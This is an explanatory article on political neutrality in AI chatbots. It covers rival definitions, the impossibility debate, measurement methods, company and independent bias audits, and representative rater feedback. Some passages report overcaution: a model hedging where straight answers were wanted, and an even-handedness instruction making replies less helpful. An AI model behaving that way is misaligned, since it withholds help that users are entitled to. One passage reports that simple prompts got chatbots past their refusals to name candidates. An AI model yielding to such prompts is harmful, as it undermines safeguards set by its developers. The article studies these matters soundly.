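# Political neutrality in chatbots: representative feedback, consensus-seeking assistants and chatbots with different values

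## What it means for a chatbot to be politically neutral

A politically neutral chatbot, in the plainest sense, gives answers that do not favour one political side over another. This became a practical concern when many people began asking political questions of chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, which run on large language models (programs that learn to produce text from huge amounts of existing text). Experiments have shown that talking with these chatbots can change people's political attitudes. In July 2025 the White House mandated "ideologically neutral" AI for government contractors, and several AI companies now tune their models against their own neutrality tests. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* that these tests never rigorously define "balance", "bias" or "neutral".

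Take a question that divides Americans: "Should the state give parents vouchers for private schools?" A voucher is tax money that parents can put towards tuition at a private or religious school. Conservatives tend to favour vouchers and liberals tend to oppose them. A chatbot could reply in at least four ways:

- It could refuse: "I don't take positions on education policy."
- It could take a side: "Yes. Vouchers give poorer parents a choice that richer parents already have."
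- It could give a balanced answer, with a short paragraph on parental choice, another on the money that public schools lose, and no verdict.
- It could fit the answer to the user. A teacher whose earlier chats suggest liberal views gets the case against vouchers, and her conservative brother gets the case for them.

Each of these answers could be called neutral. The refusal appears to favour nobody, but the parent learns nothing from it. A chatbot that gives the one-sided answer treats both sides alike if it argues just as well for the other side on request, even though the answer itself looks the least neutral. The fitted answer gives every user the same service. Most people would probably pick the balanced answer, though one participant who read such an answer for Stray and colleagues' study objected that on vouchers "there are not two sides of this coin". It is hard even to ask about vouchers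 neutrally. When the same researchers searched Reddit for real questions on 20 political issues, vouchers was the only issue on which they found no sufficiently neutral question and had to write their own.

### How a chatbot gets its political manner

During pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a vast collection, much of it from the internet. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) note in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* that this pushes a model to reproduce answers roughly as often as they occur in the text. If half the passages about vouchers are hostile, about half of the model's continuations should be too.

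Developers then fine-tune the model on examples of good replies to make it behave like an assistant, and most add reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people called raters score replies or choose the better of two. The developer uses these judgements to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how highly people would rate new answers. The developer then trains the chatbot to favour replies that the reward model scores highly. If the raters dislike pro-voucher answers, the reward model will learn to score them lower and the chatbot will give fewer of them, even if nobody wrote a rule about vouchers. Sorensen and colleagues say that the usual method aims at an average preference and treats disagreement among raters as noise.

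The last method is the system prompt, a standing instruction that the operator places before each conversation. It costs far less than retraining but may also have less effect. Anthropic puts an instruction to be even-handed before conversations on its website claude.ai, but not before requests that programmers send directly to the model. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7 with and without the instruction on pairs of prompts from opposing political sides, using another model as judge. With the instruction, consistency of tone rose from 39.3% to 50.8%, while consistency of helpfulness fell from 64.3% to 52.4%. The average of the two barely changed, and many replies went from fully helpful to partly helpful. A model that the researchers trained for consistency averaged 78.3% on the same test.

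### Rival meanings of neutrality

Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, argues that leaving people's opinions unchanged, perhaps the most natural idea of neutrality, would be a terrible goal for a chatbot. He starts from an early 2024 experiment by Yujin Potter and colleagues, in which conversations with several models moved voting intentions towards Joe Biden by up to two percentage points, although nobody had told the models to persuade. A developer could train that effect away by rerunning the experiment many times and keeping the changes to the model that brought the shift closer to zero. But this training would not distinguish good reasons for changing one's mind from bad ones. Suppose a parent who favours school vouchers asks how voucher pupils did in their exams, and the results are poor. An honest reply might change her mind, so the training would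 penalise it and reward a reply that left out the results, misstated them or argued her back to her old view.

The argument rules out zero persuasion as a training target. Opinion shifts are still of some use as a warning sign, since Stray accepts that they can come from manipulation, but one has to look at what the chatbot said to know whether manipulation caused a particular shift.

Equal treatment of mirrored requests is easier to test. One person asks for a speech in favour of vouchers, another asks for a speech against them, and a judge compares the help and tone each received. A chatbot can pass this test by serving both sides equally badly. What equal treatment requires also depends on the request. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) draws on interviews with senior experts to set separate standards for factual questions, "should" questions, open-ended questions, requests to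 argue a position, and prompts loaded with false premises or insults. A one-sided speech is appropriate when the user asks for one, but slanted as an answer to a plain question about vouchers.

A third meaning is fair inclusion of views, and the best-known version is Wikipedia's "neutral point of view" policy. Editors aim to state each position in a dispute accurately and adequately, so that its holders can recognise it as their own. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), an audit of the two online encyclopedias, breaks the idea into eight conditions, including presenting all significant viewpoints fairly and proportionally, separating facts from opinions, not exaggerating fringe views and not stating seriously contested claims as facts. Accuracy alone is not enough because, as Stray observes, a text can mislead using only true statements, for instance by citing only the studies in which voucher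 pupils did well. The conditions are difficult to apply because somebody has to decide which views are significant and whether coverage should be proportional to the number of believers, the support among experts or the strength of the evidence.

Stray's own proposal turns Wikipedia's rule into a survey that asks people on each side whether an answer fairly includes their view. The best answer is the one with the highest approval that both sides reach equally, so neutrality depends on how opponents receive the text. As Stray and colleagues note, a refusal can then be free of slant and still get low approval. Answers fitted to each user raise a different problem, because the teacher and her brother might each be delighted with their own reply without having approved the one the other saw.

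### Whether full neutrality is possible

*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) argues, partly on philosophical grounds, that no chatbot can avoid favouring some viewpoints over others. In the authors' view, the centre is also a position. For example, a proposal to give vouchers only to poor families is a compromise, but it has its own supporters and opponents. Neutrality also rests on values that not everybody shares, such as tolerance and civility, and silence favours whichever side is already stronger.

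Iwasa (2010), in *The Impossibility of Political Neutrality*, retells an example from the philosopher Alan Montefiore in which staying silent favours one side. Two children quarrel and each asks their father for support. The older and stronger child wins if he stays out of it, and also if he helps both equally. Iwasa also uses arithmetic to argue that a position in the centre can favour someone. Two citizens want −4 and 6 units of some good, so the state can supply 1, which is equally far from both. If a third citizen wants exactly 1, supplying that amount favours her, and no other amount is equally far from all three. The state could make the distances nearly equal in proportion by supplying 1,000, which nobody wants. A chatbot's refusal is somewhat like this, because it is about equally far from what anyone asked for.

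Fisher and colleagues also give technical reasons why neutrality is hard to achieve. Training texts carry the biases of the people who wrote and selected them, and the people who rate a model's answers add their own. Models also produce text partly by chance, so a chatbot that is even-handed on average can still lean in a single conversation. Neutrality would also be hard to verify, because a developer's intentions are hidden and the political consequences of an answer are uncertain.

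They do not conclude that developers should give up on neutrality, because they think a system can come closer to it without reaching it. They take this idea from the philosopher Joseph Raz, who wrote in 1986 that neutrality "can be a matter of degree". Stanford HAI's *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* (2025), a policy brief by several of the same researchers, bases its argument for approximating neutrality on the same remark.

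Iwasa reads Raz as holding that a state can neither achieve nor approximate neutrality, although a section title in Raz's *The Morality of Freedom*, "The Impossibility of Strict Political Neutrality", might seem to leave room for a looser kind. One of Raz's reasons, on Iwasa's account, is that whether an act counts as neutral depends on a baseline, and different baselines give conflicting verdicts with no rational ground for preferring one. For a question about vouchers, the baseline might be current law, public opinion or the balance of research, and an answer close to one may be far from another. If this argument is right, "more neutral" means little until someone names the measure. The claim is then modest, but a developer can test it and work with it. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* reaches such a limited verdict, "approximate neutrality", by its own standards, and does not claim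 that its definitions are the only or the best ones.

Raz also uses the father's dilemma to distinguish neutrality from fairness. By his strict usage, fair inclusion and equal approval are probably standards of fairness rather than neutrality. That would not matter to Stray, who is concerned with the purpose of neutrality, which he says is to let opponents keep trusting the same source.

### Eight approximations

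Fisher and colleagues describe eight ways to come closer to neutrality. Four apply to a single answer, three to one system's behaviour across many conversations, and one to the whole range of available systems. The researchers rate each approach for utility, safety, clarity, fairness to viewpoints and user agency, meaning people's control over what they see.

| Level | Approximation | Applied to the voucher question | Marked down on |
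|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | Refusal | The chatbot declines to answer | Utility, agency |
| Answer | Avoidance | It explains what a voucher is and stops there | Clarity, agency |
| Answer | Reasonable pluralism | It presents all reasonable positions | Safety, clarity |
| Answer | Output transparency | It gives a slanted answer and labels the slant | Safety, fairness |
| System | Uniform neutrality | It answers all users alike, whatever it knows about them | Agency |
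| System | Reflective neutrality | It mirrors each user's own politics | Safety, fairness |
| System | System transparency | The developer publishes the chatbot's known leanings | Safety, fairness |
| Ecosystem | Neutrality through diversity | Chatbots for and against vouchers exist side by side | Safety, clarity |

Uniform neutrality does best in this scoring, with a single mark against it, but the score overstates its merits. A chatbot that tells every user that vouchers are a bad idea is perfectly uniform, and Fisher and colleagues concede that such answers may still be biased. Avoidance has a less obvious problem, because simply stating what the state now spends on schools can sound like approval of the amount. The two forms of transparency inform users about a model's bias, but users who know about it can still be swayed by it. The formal definition of diversity requires only that the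 answers of different systems vary by more than some threshold, so nine chatbots against vouchers and one strongly in favour could satisfy it.

The techniques can also work against each other. Refusing is an approved technique for a single answer, but a chatbot that refuses to write a speech for vouchers and then writes one against them is biased as a system. Fisher and colleagues suggest two ways to choose among the answer-level techniques. One is a fixed decision tree, which outsiders can inspect but which copes badly with questions like whether humans cause climate change. The other is a process that learns from users' choices, which adapts better but may follow the majority.

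The researchers also checked which techniques existing models used. GPT-4o gave several viewpoints on 99.3% of political opinion questions, while DeepSeek's R1 took a side without saying so on about 21%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was too cautious. It gave a range of views on 68.8% of questions about rights in the UN's Universal Declaration, where the researchers wanted a straight answer. These models are now old, and one weakness of the method is that GPT-4o sorted the answers into categories, including its own. A human check on a small sample found 75% agreement. The researchers themselves decided which technique each question called for.

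### Three kinds of pluralism

Sorensen and colleagues come at the problem from another direction. They ask how a model could represent people who disagree, and distinguish three ways.

Overton pluralism means showing the whole range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the "Overton window", political science's term for the ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. An answer counts as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. The balanced answer on vouchers does this with two views. The main risks are choosing the wrong range of answers and creating false balance, where a weak claim seems more credible because it appears next to a strong one. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes using RLHF to train a single small model to present the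 whole range, so developers don't have to assemble it from several models.

Steerable pluralism means that a model can faithfully answer from a given perspective when asked, such as that of a Catholic supporter of vouchers or a secular opponent. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) also counts personalisation as steerable pluralism, since a personalised model follows the values of one user. Someone has to decide which perspectives are allowed, and a perspective described too broadly becomes a stereotype. For example, a model asked to answer simply as a Catholic might support vouchers, though many Catholics oppose them.

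Distributional pluralism means that a model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. If 55% of a country favours vouchers, 55% of the model's answers should too. The match appears only over many conversations, so each user may still receive a one-sided reply. This makes the approach more useful to a researcher who wants to simulate a survey than to a parent who wants advice. It also doesn't specify which population the model should match.

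Tuning seems to damage this last kind. Sorensen and colleagues compared models' answers to multiple-choice surveys with people's answers, before and after tuning, using a distance that is zero when the two sets match exactly. On a survey of global opinion, the distance from US respondents rose from 0.36 to 0.52 for Google's Gemma (7B) and from 0.37 to 0.53 for the 13B version of Meta's Llama 2. GPT-3 hardly changed on that survey, and it moved closer to people on a personality test. The researchers call this initial evidence, and the models they tested date from 2024 or earlier.

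*Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) criticises all three kinds for saying too little about how values are organised and contested in society. In the voucher debate, for example, teachers' unions, churches and parents' groups have unequal power and different stakes, which a list of viewpoints or a table of percentages might not record.

### Three designs

With representative feedback, a developer collects ratings, or rules for the chatbot to follow, from people sampled to cover the range of political opinion, and trains one chatbot on them. Supporters and opponents of vouchers would both rate its answers, so an answer could not score well just because the raters shared a political view. This method targets the bias that Fisher and colleagues trace to human feedback, but it does not change the pretraining text.

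A consensus assistant is a single chatbot built to find or write what people on opposing sides can accept. Sorensen and colleagues mention two forerunners: a DeepMind model that wrote consensus statements for groups, and Twitter's Community Notes, which relies on agreement between users who often disagree. For vouchers, the goal could be an account of the dispute that both sides call fair or, more ambitiously, a policy that both could accept.

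In an ecosystem of chatbots, no single chatbot would have to be balanced. Each would be openly built to answer from one outlook, and users could pick one or compare several. A conservative chatbot might recommend school vouchers, for example, while a secular one might object to public money for religious schools. Fisher and colleagues trace the idea to the "marketplace of ideas" that the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes described in 1919. In 2025 they judged that no such ecosystem yet existed, because most models leaned liberal. Stray objects more fundamentally that a widely used chatbot will encounter countless disputes its makers never foresaw, and that it still needs a default answer for users who have not chosen a side.

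## Which way current chatbots lean, and how this is measured

Most tests place most chatbots left of centre, but the size of the slant varies between tests, and for Grok the direction varies too. In 2026 OpenAI's models wrote mostly balanced texts in a Swedish study, gave mostly one-sided liberal arguments in an American newspaper's test, and chose Democrats almost every time when researchers made them name a candidate. The researchers gave the models different tasks, so these results contradict each other less than they seem to.

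### Five ways to look for a slant

The simplest way to measure a chatbot's political leaning is to give it a political questionnaire. Researchers show it statements such as "The state should give parents vouchers for private schools", make it agree or disagree, and turn the answers into a position on a left-right scale. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* describes giving such quizzes to seven chatbots, two of them openly political. The method is inexpensive, but ordinary users rarely ask a chatbot just to agree or disagree with a statement.

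In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) tested models on the 62 statements of a popular online quiz. The models gave substantively different answers when they weren't forced to pick an option. Their answers also changed with the wording of the instruction that forced the choice, and again when they could reply in free text. A quiz score therefore describes a model's answers under one particular instruction. Whoever writes the quiz also decides which mix of answers counts as the centre, and Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, adds that the quizzes have calibration errors of their own.

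Opinion surveys let researchers compare a chatbot with a real population instead of a centre chosen by a quiz writer. Researchers put a pollster's questions to a model and measure how far its answers are from those of the public, or of a group such as Catholics. The Economist did this with 25 models, using the World Values Survey, which covers more than 100 countries. Jurnalul's *ChatGPT are o orientare politică clară* reports that nearly all the models were on the secular and progressive side, and some were further in that direction than Sweden. But a model can differ from the public without favouring a party, and the size of the difference depends on which public is used. A model that sounds ordinary in Stockholm may sound radical in a more religious country. Most surveys are also multiple-choice, so they share the main weakness of the quizzes.

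Mirrored pairs of prompts, such as requests for a speech for school vouchers and a speech against them, can test a chatbot for political lean without agreement on where the political centre lies. They do not show how the chatbot answers a plain question about vouchers. True opposites are also hard to write. For example, "defend vouchers" and "defend public schools" are not true opposites, because many parents want both.

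Analysing long texts comes closer to ordinary use than giving chatbots questionnaires. Rozado compared the language of models with that of Republican and Democratic members of Congress. By this measure, an essay that kept repeating "school choice" might count as Republican even if it argued against vouchers. He also examined the models' policy recommendations and their tone towards public figures, and gave them questionnaires. All four methods showed a left lean in most of the chatbots in use at the time.

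Long texts are difficult to use as a measure because somebody has to judge them. A study in *npj Artificial Intelligence*, summarised in Flash.gr's *Το ChatGPT και τα άλλα chatbots δεν είναι αμερόληπτα*, had 19 models describe 3,991 political figures and then rate whether their own descriptions were positive or negative. Western models described people associated with human rights and liberal values more positively, while Chinese models did so for people associated with state stability. The language of the question also changed the tone. But since each model rated its own descriptions, a bias in its writing could also have affected its ratings.

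The bluntest method is candidate choice, in which researchers ask a chatbot whom to vote for and count the names. They hardly need a judge to rate the answers, but a forced choice between two parties can exaggerate a small lean. A model that leans very slightly towards the Democrat in every race will choose the Democrat every time, just as a model with an extreme lean would. Miyazaki and Hall used a more informative design for an election in Japan. They gave five models invented voter profiles, varied the voters' gender, region and policy views, and collected 36,300 observations on a ballot with eleven parties. With profiles like these, a researcher can see whether a model matches voters to parties sensibly or steers them all in the same direction.

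### The companies' own tests

OpenAI published *Defining and Evaluating Political Bias in LLMs* in October 2025. Its staff wrote roughly 500 prompts on 100 topics, ranging from charged liberal to charged conservative wording. An OpenAI model then graded the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, inflaming it, stating political opinions as the chatbot's own, covering one side more fully, and refusing without good reason. OpenAI reported about 30% less bias in its GPT-5 models than in their predecessors. The models showed little bias on neutral prompts and more on charged ones, especially those with a liberal slant.

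The company also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's replies to real users showed signs of political bias. That figure is low partly because most messages to ChatGPT have nothing to do with politics, so the rate for political questions alone would be more useful. OpenAI left web search out of the test, although the sources a chatbot finds can change which side it favours.

Anthropic's test, *Measuring Political Bias in Claude*, followed in November 2025 and used 1,350 mirrored pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the replies and counted a pair as even-handed if both replies were similar in depth, engagement and quality. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 itself 94%, GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. Anthropic also measured how often replies acknowledged opposing arguments. Opus 4.1 did so in 46% of replies and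 Sonnet 4.5 in 28%, so a chatbot can treat mirrored requests alike and still seldom mention the other side.

Each company wrote and graded its own test. Anthropic published its prompts and grading instructions and repeated the grading with other models, including GPT-5, so outsiders can check part of the work, but Anthropic still chose what to measure. The newer Claude Opus 4.7 scored far lower on the mirrored pairs in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, with or without the even-handedness instruction. The two tests used different prompts and grading rules, so Claude did not necessarily get worse, but a score in the nineties evidently depends a good deal on who designs the test.

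OpenAI and Anthropic both restated their aims during the 2026 election campaign. On its election page, OpenAI said it continues to "monitor bias in our models" (NPR, *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote*, 2026). Anthropic said it trains Claude to treat political viewpoints with equal depth and rigour (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). These promises about training and monitoring don't show whether the 2025 scores still hold for the current models.

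### Independent tests in 2026

The largest independent test of the year came from Sweden. Before the parliamentary election, a team led by Chalmers University of Technology had six models (Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, GPT, Grok and Mistral) write about 107 political issues, such as whether schools should be nationalised. The 77 writing tasks included analyses, opinion pieces and social media posts. The models produced just over 148,000 texts, which works out at three per model for each combination of issue and task. The researchers classified each text as positive, negative or neutral towards the proposal. Dagens PS's *Forskare* reports that they then compared the results with the positions the parties had taken in online voting-advice quizzes.

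Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) reports that the models favoured no single party and usually ended up near the middle of Swedish politics. GPT's texts were mostly neutral and balanced. Grok was the exception, and differed strongly on migration, crime and gender. Moa Johansson, a professor at Chalmers, saw more of Elon Musk's political views in Grok's texts.

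The study's size and realistic tasks make it good evidence that the five models do not strongly favor any Swedish party. It is weaker evidence that they are neutral on each issue, because a model that argued for the left's position on schools and the right's position on tax could also end up in the middle. The political middle in Sweden also differs from the one in the United States, so an American parent cannot infer from this result how the same models would handle vouchers.

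In June, the Washington Post put American questions to the models behind four chatbots. It used just over two dozen politically charged questions, according to Omni's *Är AI-chattbotar politiskt vinklade?*, and sorted the answers by whether they contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. Business Today's *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* gives the results:

| Company and chatbot | Only left-leaning arguments | Both sides | Only right-leaning arguments |
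|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | about 80% | about 17% | about 3% |
| Anthropic (Claude) | 43% | 57% | none |
| xAI (Grok) | about 40% | 27% | 33% |
| Google (Gemini) | about 7% | about 93% | none |

There are so few questions that one answer moves a score by three or four percentage points. Claude and Grok therefore differ by only about one answer in the left-leaning column, but the gap between ChatGPT and Gemini is too wide for one or two questions to explain. Grok looks balanced if you subtract its right-leaning answers from its left-leaning ones, but it gave both sides less often than Claude did. A parent who asks about vouchers once is not much better served by a chatbot that varies which side it argues for than by one that always argues for the same side.

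IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* reports a test by Convovo, a commercial research and design studio for conversational AI led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh. Convovo asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 races for Congress and state governor in the 2026 midterm elections. It used the models' APIs, the programming interfaces through which developers build models into their own products. The prompt included the instruction "Name one candidate. Don't hedge, waffle, or list both sides without deciding." Grok 4.7 named Republicans in 92% of its answers, and GPT-6.1 Sol named Democrats in 97%. They agreed on a candidate in fewer than 10% of races.

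When the researchers asked the consumer versions of ChatGPT and Grok the same thing, both declined to choose. OpenAI objected that the study therefore did not reflect what ChatGPT users see. Parikh replied that simple prompts could get past the refusals, and that the recommendations then largely matched his earlier findings.

Convovo's method can show which way a model leans under pressure, because the prompt is public, the number of races is large, and anyone can count party labels. It can't show how strong the lean is, because the prompt forbids answers that would show the model was undecided. The prompt also gives no information about the voter, so a model has no legitimate basis for preferring either candidate. The five hundred races aren't independent pieces of evidence, since one habit, such as preferring the candidate with the more generous health plan, could decide most of them. The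 percentages don't measure the share of ChatGPT or Grok users who get partisan advice.

CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes a Princeton University audit in which 160 ChatGPT users in five states with close Senate races installed a browser extension. The extension sent the same election questions through each person's own account in the days before the vote. Two models from different companies judged the replies and found an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. However, the answers leaned slightly towards the user's own party when ChatGPT could draw on its memory of that user.

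The researchers repeated the audit a week after the election with 167 users, putting questions in the past tense where that made sense. This time ChatGPT named a candidate as the better match in 34 of 616 answers, usually a Democrat, according to CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have* (2026). Before the vote, 78% of its answers to requests for voting advice cited Democracy Works, the official voting-information source that OpenAI had built into ChatGPT. Afterwards, none did. Either the new tense or the change in sources could explain why ChatGPT named a match more often. The researchers call both sets of results preliminary.

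### Why tests disagree about the same model

OpenAI's models and Grok illustrate the problem best, because several teams tested them in the same year:

| Test | What the model had to do | OpenAI's model | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chalmers University of Technology | Write texts on Swedish issues | Mostly neutral | Far from the middle on migration, crime and gender |
| Washington Post, in Business Today | Answer charged questions | Only left-leaning arguments in about 80% of answers | Left-leaning only in about 40%, right-leaning only in 33% |
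| Convovo, in IBTimes UK | Name one candidate, with web search | Democrat in 97% of answers | Republican in 92% of answers |
| Convovo, in IBTimes UK | Name one candidate, without web search | Democrat in 24 of 30 races | No choice in 27 of 30 races |
| Princeton audit, in CITP Blog | Answer voting questions in users' own accounts | Outright recommendation in 2 of 576 answers | Not tested |

Results disagree partly because studies test different versions of a chatbot. A model accessed through the API may lack the instructions, memory and safeguards of the consumer app, and small changes to these can matter a lot. In 2025 the New York Times put 41 political questions to Grok and reran them with the system prompts that xAI had used at different times. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*, the changes had moved Grok to the right on more than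 half of the questions by 11 July. A business version without those prompts gave much more neutral answers. Such differences between versions may help to explain why Americans in another study, reported in *AI’s Political Architecture*, judged Grok the most left-wing of the major models released by late summer 2025.

Scoring rules also differ. Suppose a chatbot answers the voucher question with three paragraphs on the harm to public schools and one sentence on parental choice. The Washington Post would presumably sort this answer under "both sides". A judge who looks for unequal coverage would give it a lower score. If the user then demanded a verdict, the chatbot might well oppose vouchers.

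Results also go out of date. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) describes one remedy, asking the models a fixed set of questions repeatedly throughout a campaign. Because the questions stay the same, any change in the answers must come from the models, their safeguards or events. However, researchers cannot follow up on a strange reply. Most of the 2026 tests were run at only one point in time, and a new version of Grok or GPT could make any of them obsolete within weeks.

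### When a one-sided answer is simply correct

A test can also wrongly score an accurate answer as slanted. An accurate report of poor exam results among voucher pupils will please opponents of vouchers. The answer becomes slanted if the chatbot concludes from the results that vouchers are wrong, because whether poor results outweigh a parent's right to choose is a question of values that no study can settle.

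The Decoder reports that in June 2025 Grok said violence by right-wing Americans "tends to be more deadly", a claim that several studies support. Musk accused it of repeating the established media and promised a fix. After a new instruction in July, Grok answered that the left had been associated with more violent incidents since 2016. The two answers use different measures, deaths and incidents, so they don't directly contradict each other. To find the slant, a tester would have to check both claims and then ask why Grok used each measure.

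Candidate advice raises the same difficulty. In the Princeton follow-up, users named a priority, such as the cost of childcare, and asked whom they should have voted for. ChatGPT suggested mostly Democrats. It may have answered the question well if those candidates had the fuller childcare plans, but checking this would require comparing the candidates' programmes.

Factual errors amount to slant only if they hurt one side more. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports on a study by a democracy nonprofit in which 13.9% of answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate. Claude gave one user voter registration deadlines for Michigan that were too late, which could keep a voter of either party from voting. Some tests don't separate such errors from slant. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing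 Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that, according to a company called Forum AI, chatbots' answers about elections failed on "accuracy, bias, or source selection" 90% of the time. That figure counts an answer with a wrong date the same as one with a partisan argument.

### Where the slant comes from

Training text is an obvious possible cause of the slant, and the Economist's survey comparison offers a little evidence for it. Jurnalul reports that Talkie, a model trained only on texts from before 1931, gave considerably more conservative answers than the other models. So the text matters, though one unusual model isn't enough to establish how much of the modern slant it explains. Even Talkie's answers were less traditional than the prevailing values in some Latin American and African countries.

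Convovo's test without web search separates what a model learned in training from what it finds online. GPT-6.1 Sol still preferred Democrats when given only the candidates' names, and Parikh concluded that the preference is "in the weights", the numbers that training sets inside a model. Grok's preference for Republicans disappeared without search. With search on, Grok looked more often for candidates' positions on immigration, taxes, crime and energy, and 39% of its answers cited a Christian conservative voter guide. GPT searched more for healthcare and abortion and sometimes overlooked the Republican candidate. Thirty races are a small sample, but the difference between the two models is large.

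Later training can also change a model's political leaning. Rozado points to studies in which fairly cheap fine-tuning on politically skewed texts made models lean left, right or towards the centre. A company could therefore slant its model unintentionally if its examples of good answers came mostly from people with similar views.

Safety tuning might also contribute to a political lean. Developers train chatbots to avoid insults and hateful claims about groups of people. If this training makes a model more cautious with arguments against immigration than with arguments for it, conservatives will get less help with their speeches. This is plausible, but none of the 2026 tests isolates the effect. The consumer apps' refusals show only that safeguards can hide a preference, which Parikh was able to bring out again with a simple prompt.

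*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) put about 1,500 questions from Pew Research Center surveys to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. For each question, it compared the probabilities a model gave to the possible answers with the shares of Americans who chose them. Models not tuned with human feedback gave answers closest to those of people with lower incomes and moderate views. The OpenAI models tuned with feedback from human raters gave answers closer to those of liberal, well-educated and wealthier people, and further from those of the public as a whole. One of these models gave approval of Joe Biden a probability of more than 99%, when Americans were deeply divided about him.

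The researchers noted that this pattern resembled what OpenAI had published about its raters, who were mostly young and had been to college. The resemblance makes the raters a plausible cause but does not prove that they were responsible. OpenAI had also written the raters' instructions and chosen the example answers, and either could have moved the models in the same direction. To separate these causes, a developer would have to train the same model twice with the same instructions and change only the people who judge its answers.

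## The case for training on feedback from people of all political views

Supporters of representative feedback argue that a chatbot learns how to answer from its raters, so the raters should resemble the public it serves. OpenAI's early raters did not, since they were mostly young and college-educated. Supporters propose changing the raters and leaving the rest of the training as it is.

González Barman, Lohse and de Regt (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an ethical and an epistemic argument for representative feedback. The ethical argument is that a chatbot tuned by a narrow group is likely to repeat that group's moral biases. The epistemic argument is that people in different social positions notice different things. In their example, primatologists explained social hierarchies mainly through the males until more women entered the field and saw how active the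 females were. Something similar could happen when people rate a chatbot's answers about school vouchers. A parent with only one school within driving distance might notice that an answer praising "choice" offers her nothing. A devout parent might object that the answer treats religious schools only as a legal problem. Raters who all live in cities and have degrees could miss both faults without meaning to favour anyone.

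### Three reasons for asking raters

Whether raters need to be representative depends on why the developer wants their feedback. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for raters. They can judge answers as the developer would if it had the time, or provide evidence about something the developer doesn't know. They can also have authority, a right to a say that comes from representing the public, rather like a small legislature.

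| Role of the rater | What the rater judges in an answer on vouchers | Whom to recruit |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-in | Whether the company would approve of it | People who judge as the company would |
| Evidence about facts | Whether it reports the exam results correctly | People who know the research |
| Evidence about opinion | Whether most people would find it fair | A sample of the public, or good judges of public opinion |
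| Authority | Whether the chatbot should answer in this way | A random, representative sample of the public |

If the people who rate a chatbot's answers are stand-ins for its developers, they do not need to resemble the public. OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, to their own preferences, and they tended to reject applicants for the rating work who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. On this view, a liberal company that wanted liberal answers would have no reason to recruit conservatives.

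A few education researchers would give better evidence about exam results than a random sample of the public. A representative sample is the obvious source of evidence about what the public thinks is fair, as in an opinion poll, but Coyne allows that a few people with a good sense of public opinion might do instead. The sample is irreplaceable only when the raters serve as a source of authority rather than evidence. Nobody elected them, so their claim to a say rests on random selection from the people they represent.

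Coyne thinks political controversies call for authority. His example is whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US election or refuse to answer. Who won is a matter of fact, but he argues that the public should have a say in whether the chatbot refuses. He also gives reasons against this. A company has a legitimate interest in how its product talks to users, and letting raters decide makes it less clear who is responsible for harm.

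A developer that gives raters authority cannot then drop them because they disagree with it, or treat low agreement among them as a sign of poor work. Coyne warns that a company might advertise its raters as independent while keeping control, and so appear to have given up responsibility that it still has.

### From a population to a trained model

The developer first has to decide which population the raters should represent. American adults, American voters and the worldwide users of ChatGPT would probably judge an answer on vouchers differently. Collecting users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks would not settle the matter. González Barman and colleagues expect these to come disproportionately from younger and better-educated people, and from people who like to give feedback.

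The next step is to set quotas, the numbers of raters to recruit from each group. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, matched their British and American samples to census figures for age, ethnicity and gender, which required at least 300 people per country. They also asked participants about religion, but their demographic questions did not include party or ideology. A sample that matches the census can therefore still have too few conservatives. To set political quotas, a developer needs another source, such as election results or polls.

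The number of quotas also grows quickly as traits are added. Three political groups, four religious groups and two levels of education make 24 combinations. With 1,000 raters, each combination has about 42 on average, and some, such as secular conservatives without a degree, may have almost none. A developer can instead set quotas for each trait separately, but then most of the conservatives might be graduates.

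The prompts have to cover contested topics, since the raters' politics will hardly affect how they judge a recipe. Kirk and colleagues let participants write their own prompts, but asked them to spend some conversations on their values and some on controversial subjects. Asking for controversial subjects led to more conversations about abortion, gender and the Israel–Palestine conflict. This method lets people raise what matters to them, but few of them judge the same answer, so their ratings are hard to compare. A fixed list of prompts solves that problem, but whoever writes the list decides which issues to include.

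The raters then judge the answers, and their role depends on how the question is worded. Raters asked "Which answer would most people find fair?" provide evidence about opinion, while those asked "Should the chatbot be able to say this?" have authority over what it can say. Coyne finds that many instructions leave the raters' role unclear, so some may be guessing what the company wants while others give their own view.

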